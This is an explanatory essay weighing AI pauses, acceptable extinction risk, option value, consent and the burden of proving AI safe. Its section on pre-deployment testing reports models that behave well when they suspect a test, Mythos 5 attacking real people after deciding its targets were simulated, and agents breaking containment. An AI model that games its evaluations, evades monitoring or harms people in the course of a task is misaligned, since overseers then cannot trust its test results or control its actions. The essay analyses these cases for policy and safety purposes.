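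Some readers mistook the 2% for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but he also gave about 2% as the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favored continuing with "extreme caution". In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update".

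Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses Aaronson's term for the risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI in general. He warns against applying it to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it would seem to be acceptable for the next, and for every release by a rival company. After 35 releases the chance that humanity is still alive would be

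0.98^35 ≈ 0.49.

To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, developers would have to hold each one to about 1 in 1,700.

This arithmetic assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether present training methods produce dangerous goals, then several safe releases are some evidence that later ones will be safe. But each model is more capable than the last, so the safety of weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones.

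Häggström's warning holds even if the total risk is lower than 51%. A person who would take a 2% risk to get the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions has not agreed to take the same risk for one slightly better chatbot, let alone to take it 35 times.

Jones's one-off limits have the same weakness. Fourteen launches, each with a 4.9% risk, would leave humanity with less than a 50% chance of survival. His stopping rule is safer in this respect because it adds up the risk from every year and requires society to stop once people have too much to lose.

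### Objections to the utility functions

With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 0.5%, Jones's first model implies that society should run AI for 140 years, until people are 1.2 million times richer, at a total risk of 50%. The smaller the yearly risk, the larger the total risk society should accept, up to a limit of 63%. In the second model, logarithmic utility makes any risk short of certain extinction worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. With a γ of 2, the total risk in the first model never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

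But nobody has observed how much people value being 55 times richer than the average American. Economists estimate γ from choices over a much narrower range, and small changes in the utility curve have large effects far outside that range. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes another economic model in which people with realistic risk aversion would accept an extinction risk of less than one in 100,000. Choosing a different utility function can therefore give almost any answer from one in three to practically zero, so the models are better for showing what a person must believe to accept a given risk than for setting the right limit.

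Another problem is how Jones counts people. If he discounts the future much less, halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than 90%, even with a γ of 3. This is partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, without that growth, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

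harsimony shows that if AI also raises birth rates, the acceptable risk in Jones's formula keeps rising with population growth, eventually past 100%. Different ways of valuing population size limit the acceptable risk to between 8% and 52%. In both cases, a larger population later offsets the chance of killing everyone now, which few people would accept as compensation.

### Whether extinction is one more cost

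In Jones's models, as in Bostrom's, a 10% chance of human extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two are different, and that distinguishing them could lower the maximum risk that growth would justify.

Economists' estimates of the value of a life probably understate what people would give up to avoid extinction, because they are based largely on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. A roofer who accepts a small risk of falling expects his children to outlive him. His pay doesn't account for an extinction, in which his children would die too, along with everyone who might have remembered him or carried on his work.

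This objection strengthens the case for spending on safety, which was already strong for people who care only about themselves. It also weakens the comparison between AI and cancer, because the two risks can be measured in the same units only for someone with no attachments to other people.

The models also omit the option of waiting. Jones says it may be best to delay AI while people can still make it safer, and to apply calculations like his only once they can't. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a post, extends Jones's model to include a pause. A coding error affected the post's original results on pauses, and in August 2025 Houlden reported that the corrected code does find some cases in which society should pause before going ahead.

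## Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting to learn

A developer who delays launching an AI system can usually still launch it later, but cannot undo the launch of a lethal one. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it in 1974 for the choice between developing and preserving wilderness, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. If one option is irreversible and better information is coming, someone who compares only average outcomes will choose the irreversible option too often, because she ignores the chance to learn while she can still act on what she learns. This is true even if she is not risk-averse.

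### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the first period is the next two years and the second is all the time after that. A safe AI system brings gains worth 4 points in the first period and 16 in the second. A dangerous one kills nearly everyone, which counts as −100 points whichever period it happens in. The system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a two-year test will show whether it is.

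| Plan | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +20 | −100 | 8 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then launch without a test | +16 | −100 | 4.4 |
| Wait, then launch only if the test shows it is safe | +16 | 0 | 14.4 |

Waiting for the test is better than launching now, because the delay reduces the expected value by 3.6 points while the test removes an expected loss of 10 points. Launching now is still better than never launching, or than a delay in which nobody learns anything.

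The result depends on how good the test is. If it always passes a safe system but catches a dangerous one only with probability q, waiting is worth 4.4 + 10q, which is more than the 8 points from launching now only if q is above 36%. Even with a perfect test, launching now is better if the delay destroys more than about 11 of the 20 points, perhaps because many of the people who would have benefited die before the launch.

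Irreversibility matters just as much. If people could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 5 points, launching now would be worth 17.5, while waiting for the test would still be worth 14.4.

Even if a test would be useless, it is best not to launch at all when the chance of danger is above about 17%, because launching then has a negative expected value. Irving expects the answers to AI's most important questions to come too late. If he is right, waiting for them has little option value. But at his 50% estimate of the danger, launching would have an expected value of −40 points, so the case against it would not depend on option value.

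### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In the paper's main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If it comes, half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output.

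Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the new technology is safe. By their formula, the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Industries should therefore switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If output grows at 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, the formula implies that no industry should switch for the first 18 years and that full adoption should take about 40.

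A better technology can justify a slower rollout, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because faster growth makes the distant future more valuable compared with the few years people lose by waiting. If the technology grows at 3.8%, the first industries should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. If the possible damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

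The exact figures deserve little weight. The model works only if growth stays below the 4% rate at which it discounts the future, so it cannot describe the 10% growth in Jones's examples. It also concerns the use of AI, not its training. In the model, companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider two remedies, taxes and rules that keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. A government could adopt either while still letting laboratories train new systems.

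The most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. During those first 18 years no industry uses it, yet everyone grows steadily more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede that early use might teach people more or add to the risk.

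### Learning by use

In the main model of economist Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), regulators learn about a harm only if people use the AI, and wider use makes the harm more likely to show up.

Imagine a product that brings 10 points of benefit per period but has a 35% chance of also doing 30 points of damage per period. Using it everywhere for one period is worth

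10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5,

so a regulator who could learn nothing would refuse it. But suppose that a period of full use would reveal any harm, and that she could then withdraw the product. Ignoring discounting, two periods are worth

−0.5 + 0.65 × 10 = 6,

and she should allow it immediately.

If nobody can withdraw the product, using it everywhere for both periods is worth −1 and refusing it is worth 0. Releasing it to half the market first is worth +1, because there is an even chance of discovering any harm before the other half adopts it. So when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should slow down to learn, but a mildly pessimistic one may have reason to allow a limited release.

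This fits some of AI's harms well. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. The payroll studies of young workers, for example, were possible only because employers had already started using AI. But learning this way can do a lot of harm. In Business & Finance, Gans gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded gasoline and the refrigerant Freon. Governments banned both only after lead had poisoned people and Freon had damaged the ozone layer.

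The argument does not extend to extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Gans mostly considers more familiar harms, and even in his own model the best policy becomes very cautious as the stakes rise. If the damage is 1,000 points instead of 30 and nobody can undo adoption, even a limited release is not justified once the chance of harm is above 1.5%.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

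*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from use and from the passage of time, including cases where each affects what people learn from the other. For instance, a side effect may become visible only after years and change how researchers interpret earlier results. In the model, a company can scale up a technology but never scale it down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to other people or gain more than they do from success.

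Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however little it cares about the harm. A company that stays below the cap usually does so because it might soon learn something bad, and its caution protects everyone else too. They also prove that, among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

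A pause is a speed limit that stays fixed until new evidence justifies raising it. A government cannot use the theorem alone to decide when to impose one, because the right limit depends on the regulator's estimates of the danger and of how quickly she will learn about it. The model also has only one company and assumes the regulator can enforce the limit, so it leaves out rival firms and countries.

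The three papers agree that irreversible harm can be a reason for caution, but they disagree about how people learn about the harm. For AI, that depends on the danger. Waiting can reveal the slower effects of systems already in use, such as what happens to people who never got a first job, but not how a more capable model would behave if nobody builds one. Developers can learn that by testing the model in confinement, which Gans calls "lab learning", but only if they can contain it. If they can't, a pause in training has option value only if researchers can learn something useful from weaker systems in the meantime.

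Option value is also a reason for people who don't want a pause now to make one possible later. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) calls this "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views here, thinks there is a strong case for being able to restrain development if clearer evidence of danger appears. This ability takes resources to build, even if nobody ever uses it, but a society without it cannot act on a warning.

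### Whether a pause would ever end

Waiting has option value only if people can still build superintelligence afterwards. In an essay, wolajacy attributes much of AI's recent progress to rising investment, which depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment, and expects investors to pull out during a pause. The essay concludes that now may be the best chance anyone will get to build superintelligence, and that never building it would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk".

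Political habit could have the same effect. Bostrom warns that governments might keep extending a short moratorium without ever formally making it permanent. An official who approves a restart will be blamed if it goes badly, but nobody can name the patients who will die because of another year's delay. Carlsmith points out that countries would find it easier to agree on a halt than on how to approve further development, since an international body might need to see companies' secret algorithms to judge whether their systems are safe. Some supporters of a pause hope it will become a habit. According to *AI pause the case for ASAP*, pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again later.

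Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, rejected this worry three weeks before wolajacy's essay appeared. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares it to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are "probably not going to forget about it". She also finds it strange to sacrifice so much to keep the decision with people alive now, as if later generations would be much less able to act.

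Grace is right that people would not forget AI, but they might still not allow it. Human cloning is a precedent, though a weak one. Many countries have banned it for more than twenty years and show little sign of lifting the bans, but few people want to clone anyone, while companies, armies and patients all have strong reasons to want better AI.

The argument about investment applies better to a ban on all AI than to a pause in training. During a training pause, companies could still sell their existing systems, so they would keep much of their income and many of their staff. Chips would also continue to improve, as wolajacy accepts. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in 25 years. Far more people could then afford to break a ban, and better algorithms would make any computing power outside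 the ban's control more dangerous, as Carlsmith notes. A delay of decades therefore seems more likely than a permanent one, though the difference would matter little to a 70-year-old who needs the cures.

Advocates can design a pause so that it is easier to end. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving describes a pause in which a single company stops training but starts again if others do not follow. The company moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A planned end date helps investors, but it cannot bind the politicians in office when that date arrives.

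### Which mistake people could correct

In the two-period example, never launching is worth 0 and launching now is worth 8, which is consistent with wolajacy's claim that a moderate risk is better than never building. Waiting can still be the best choice. A pause might become permanent, and it would then be worth 0. The table shows how high the chance of that can be before launching now becomes better.

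| | Perfect test | Test that catches half of dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of danger | 44% | 15% |
| 15% chance of danger | 85% | 67% |

The possibility that a pause becomes permanent is therefore a strong objection to pausing when the danger is modest and the tests are poor. But when the danger is 15%, even with the poorer test, launching immediately is better only if the chance that the pause never ends is above about two in three.

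Grace calls the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" compared with those of too little. That gives too little weight to the people who would die during a long delay, but the survivors could still change course, which would be impossible after extinction.

A mistaken pause may be harder to notice, however. Nobody sees the cures that researchers would have found, and if no disaster occurs, supporters can credit the pause whether or not there was any danger. People could keep a bad pause going for years because they would see so little evidence against it. A government that wants to be able to correct this mistake should decide before the pause starts what evidence would end it, and let researchers continue the work that could produce that evidence.

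## Consent, and who must prove that AI is safe

Bostrom and Jones add up gains and losses across many people. Someone could accept the most favorable of their sums and still object that nobody asked the people whose lives were at stake. On this view, a developer wrongs a person by exposing her to a risk of death without her consent, even if the gamble improves her prospects.

Häggström introduces the idea with a story about a taxi. A family is riding in it when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5. The odds are known in the taxi but not for a new AI model, and far more is at stake with AI. The driver also asked his passengers,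 whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver.

The difference in stakes only partly supports him. AI endangers more people, but it might also bring cures, which are worth much more than five minutes. A passenger having a heart attack might well tell the driver to jump, though she would be choosing for everyone else in the car too.

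Scientists have taken a risk like this before. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but in their report they called "further work on the subject highly desirable". The project tested its bomb anyway in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that then, and they did not ask anyone else whether to take the risk.

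### When people may endanger one another

Decker replies that risking other people's deaths cannot be wrong in itself, because everyone does it. A commuter might run somebody over, and a person with flu might infect someone by talking to them. Decker thinks that anyone who opposes AI on principle because it endangers others would struggle to avoid hypocrisy.

Sven Ove Hansson, who discussed the dying lake, answered this in a 2003 paper on the ethics of risk. He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because drivers endanger one another but each benefits from being able to drive, and all of them follow rules that keep the danger low.

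AI development does not clearly meet Hansson's condition. A farmer in Malawi would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, but she imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders, and nobody has promised her a share of the profits or the medicine. Bostrom's averages could favor a launch even if only a tenth of the population got the medicine, but Hansson's condition would rule out such a launch. A developer could come closer to meeting the condition by guaranteeing everyone access to the benefits, though the risk would still have to be low enough for each person to gain.

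*Contractualists* also refuse to add up benefits across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if any rules that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Applying this test means comparing people's complaints one at a time. But contractualists disagree about whether to assess a complaint before or after the outcome is known.

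Johann Frick defends judging a choice by each person's prospects in advance. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Every parent has reason to prefer the riskier vaccine, so Frick thinks doctors may use it, although about 1,000 children will die. If we instead judge by the complaints of those who end up worse off, doctors should use the safer vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralyzed leg.

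The table applies the test of individual prospects to AI, with entries in expected years of life. It uses Bostrom's assumption that a safe launch would give everyone another 1,400 years on average, and a separate assumption that a year of research removes a tenth of the risk.

| Person, with chance of dying this year | Launch now at 20% risk | Launch in a year at 18% | Launch now at 50% risk | Launch in a year at 45% |
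|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old (0.07%) | 1,120 | 1,148 | 700 | 770 |
| 80-year-old (5%) | 1,120 | 1,092 | 700 | 732 |
| Seriously ill patient (50%) | 1,120 | 575 | 700 | 386 |

If the risk is 50%, both the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old gain from waiting a year. If it is 20%, the 20-year-old gains 28 years from the delay and the 80-year-old loses 28. But in both cases the patient loses far more than anyone else gains. Contractualists compare individual complaints one against one instead of adding them up, so one such patient could outweigh billions of healthy people who would prefer to wait. This conclusion is very hard to accept, and it suggests that more matters than each person's prospects.

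Judging a policy by the complaints of those who eventually lose from it does not help much. If AI kills everyone, every victim has the strongest possible complaint, but so does a patient who dies during a delay that turns out to have been unnecessary. This approach would also rule out air travel, which will almost certainly kill somebody on the ground eventually, because that person would have a stronger complaint than a passenger who had to take the train. A contractualist can avoid banning flights by giving less weight to complaints about unlikely harms, but that is close to judging by people's prospects.

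### A veto for everyone

Doctors need a patient's *informed consent*, which means that she must understand the treatment and be free to refuse it. Häggström doubts that this rule can extend to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one objector could stop almost any power station, vaccination campaign or new railway. Hansson, whom he quotes, thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The closest comparison Häggström finds is geoengineering, where a few countries might try to cool the whole planet.

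He therefore settles for collective consent. He argues that AI companies should not go ahead without the population's democratic agreement, because even a safe superintelligence would transform work and every other part of society. He thinks this agreement would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

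This demand is more workable, but it gives up much of the original complaint. If three of the four people in the taxi vote to jump the bridge, the fourth can still object to being killed. American voters also couldn't consent for people in India, who would face the same danger. A vote would at least make the decision accountable to some of the people it affects, unlike an executive's decision. But an electorate that understood the risk might choose to accept it, and Häggström's argument from consent would then give him no reason to object.

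### The complaint of the sick and the old

The patient in the table never agreed to a pause either. If it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent, she might say that those who delay her treatment are wronging her in the same way.

Many philosophers think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from the tide. They may drive on without stopping to help someone else, but they may not drive over a person trapped in the road. Similarly, the patient's need does not entitle a developer to kill bystanders on her behalf. Someone who judges acts only by their results would reject this distinction and compare the deaths on each side.

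However, launching AI creates only a chance of killing people, and we accept some danger to strangers for the sake of a rescue. An ambulance may speed through a town without each pedestrian's consent because the added danger is small, the driver follows rules, and any pedestrian may need an ambulance one day. But nobody would let an ambulance drive in a way that had a one in ten chance of killing the whole town, even to save a dying patient.

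It also matters who pauses development. A company that pauses its own work is not providing a treatment, which it may have had no duty to invent. A government that imposes a moratorium prevents others from providing one, which is more like holding back a lifeguard. The government can justify this if the lifeguard's method would drown other swimmers, but not if it is blocking a medical system that endangers nobody. The sick therefore have their strongest complaint against a broad ban that stops specialized AI along with dangerous systems.

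### Who has to prove what

Suppose that society would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe and that credible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. Neither developers nor their opponents can then show whether the risk is above or below 1%, so the decision depends almost entirely on who has the *burden of proof*. Developers cannot launch if they have to show that the risk is below 1%, but they can if their opponents have to show that it is above 1%.

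Häggström argues that the burden of proof belongs to developers, who should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. That seems fair, since they create the danger, profit from the product and hold most of the evidence. Governments treat drug companies the same way, although patients sometimes die waiting for drugs that turn out to work.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 proposes a prohibition that would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and with strong public support. It sets no numerical threshold for either condition. Scientists are far from such a consensus, since the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. If "broad" means nearly unanimous, a small group of doubters would have something close to the veto that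 Häggström thought unworkable. Because both conditions must be met, the prohibition would stay in place if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it.

AI companies have begun to accept part of this burden. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful behavior.) Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that governments consider using such cases to check whether companies comply with future rules. OpenAI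 calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to try. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it gets weaker as models improve. The breakouts of 2026 have weakened the argument from control, although OpenAI's monitoring has since become faster. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September, the system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*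 (2026).

It also matters who judges the case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, the company's leaders can approve or reject its safety group's recommendations, with a board committee overseeing them. In November 2026 the company began letting four outside organizations assess its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is an improvement, but assessors who can only report problems have much less power than a regulator who can refuse a license.

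Later that month Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they did not say where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal would require developers to show that their systems are safe before going further. But no developer can fail the test until someone specifies the first threshold and the evidence required.

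### Testing a system that suspects a test

Häggström gives three reasons why tests before deployment cannot prove that a model is safe. Testers can try only a small part of what millions of users will do. Testing also requires giving staff access to the model, which is unsafe if the model is good at manipulating people. And if the model can deceive its testers, the results are worthless unless the testers already know that it won't deceive them, which is what they were trying to find out.

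His worry about deception has become more pressing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended.

Imagine a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and it would suspect one 96% of the time, as often as the early Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in the institute's tests. A safe system always passes. After one pass, the chance that the system is dangerous is

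(0.1 × 0.96) ÷ (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9) ≈ 9.6%,

so the test has taught the developers almost nothing. If a dangerous system suspected only half of the tests, a pass would lower the figure to 5.3%.

This does not describe Mythos 5.2 itself, which may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized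 the tests.

Tests can show that a system is dangerous much more convincingly than they can show that it is safe. During one of the institute's tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in re-creations of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

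### What proof would be enough

Häggström would accept some risk from AI. He says he would not object to a risk of 1 in 10^30, and that his own limit is far above this but far below the present danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Requiring certainty instead would amount to a permanent ban, because nobody can prove that a technology carries no risk.

Even a modest limit on risk is hard to demonstrate by experience. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3n attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in n attempts. Confirming the limit of 1 in 1,700 per release, which followed from Häggström's warning about repeated releases, would therefore take about 5,100 releases without a catastrophe.

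Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from what they know about the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers also use several layers of protection, but they can't confidently multiply the failure rates, because a model clever enough to escape its containment may also be able to fool its monitors.

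More convincing evidence would probably have to include a way to inspect a model's goals without relying on its behavior, and containment that holds against determined attacks by outside experts. The standard of proof could also rise with the danger. Training a moderately stronger model in a sealed laboratory should need less proof than releasing a superintelligent one.

No developer could currently meet a strict standard for superintelligence, so imposing one now would stop its development for an unknown length of time, as supporters of a pause should admit. This does not make the standard unreasonable, since the obstacle is that nobody yet understands these systems well enough. But research must be able to meet the standard eventually. Its supporters should specify what evidence they would accept, the highest risk they would tolerate, and who would decide. Without those details, opponents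 can fairly suspect that no proof would satisfy the standard's supporters.

### What the public wants

Public opinion is relevant if the public's agreement matters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

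A Quinnipiac poll, also from September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

Häggström believes there is a "silent majority" in the West for pulling the brakes. These polls are consistent with that but do not establish it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want it slowed but not paused. AP-NORC's published results include no question about a pause, and its respondents had many different worries. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, which a pause in training would do little to protect. About half of the respondents also thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation.

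In a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. However, the institute campaigns for a prohibition on developing it, and the figure combines people who would wait with people who would never allow it. A better test of support for a pause would specify what would stop and for how long, and mention the medical treatments that a pause might delay.

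American polls also cover only Americans. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. These feelings don't show whether people would accept the risk or support a pause, but the regional difference makes it harder for any one country to claim that it is deciding on behalf of everyone.

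## Whether a pause would lower the risk

A duty to prevent a disaster gives developers a reason to pause only if pausing makes the disaster less likely. Proving that the danger is worse does not show that a pause would reduce it. A pause might even raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

Nobody can test by experiment whether a pause would lower the risk, because there is no second world to compare with ours. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, and each depends heavily on one or two assumptions.

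### Danger from standing still and from moving forward

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month, whether or not anyone is training a stronger model. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose behavior nobody yet understands, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however slowly the gain comes.

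A pause in training stops only the step hazard, which is the risk from building a new model, and only until training resumes. It lowers the total risk only by giving safety research time to make the next model less dangerous. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model now in use has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each month, and building the next one carries a 10% chance. If the next model is built after a year's pause in which nobody learns anything, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^12 × 0.9, or about 11%, compared with 10% if it is built today. If safety research during that year halves the danger of the new model, the total falls to about 6%.

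A company could also withdraw its current model, which would end the state hazard too. Its customers would lose the service, and its safety researchers might lose the system they were studying.

### Safety research first, then development

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the U.S. government to slow the leading companies:

- a temporary pause in improving frontier models, with all computing power going to customers
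- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies do their AI research with older models, for example nine months behind their best
- a cap on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

Gan tests rules like these in a scenario built on the group's own judgments. In this scenario, companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. There is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during those months, though this would not necessarily mean everyone dies. A rival would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader who stopped, so Gan allows a delay of no more than 12 months at any stage.

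The main policy in the paper, "learn-then-replay", begins with a year in which the leading lab puts all its computing power into safety research. The lab then does the 18 months of development it would have done anyway, a year late. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After a year the lab has four times as much, so the development that would have taken half of its chips now takes an eighth, leaving the other seven-eighths for continued safety research.

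In the scenario, this cuts the risk from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for the full 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years of services, because AI improves so quickly that most of the value comes in the later years.

These results depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan derives a figure from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that strict outside oversight would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. If that oversight has the same effect as a one-year pause, each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. The 8% result assumes research that is 69% as productive. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and does not test whether it does.

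The table uses other guesses in Gan's formula for a simple one-year pause at the start of the 18 months. In this scenario, safety research continues at its usual level and computing power stays constant.

| Later danger removed by each month of safety research | Risk of losing control (75% without a pause) |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% (Gan's figure) | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

Gan also works out when a government's promises would be impossible to keep. In the scenario, the government promises to keep the total hazard below about 5% a month and to finish within the permitted delay. The final model must then become about 57 times safer, which means halving its danger 5.8 times. With every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, the lab would need 34 months, and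 no rule would let the government keep both promises.

A monthly limit is also weaker than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total risk would be about 59%.

The best time to pause depends on similar guesses. Under Gan's basic assumptions, a year-long pause that moves computing power from development to safety works best at the very start, when it cuts the risk to 15%. If safety research instead triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final models, the best time to start is about nine months in. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%, a small gain for a plan like Bostrom's, which is to hurry first and pause briefly later.

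Under the basic assumptions, pausing in the final six weeks or so would raise the risk even if research during the pause were productive, because the lab would have an extremely dangerous model in use the whole time. Bostrom's plan avoids this only if the lab can contain the finished system during the pause.

### A rival who carries on

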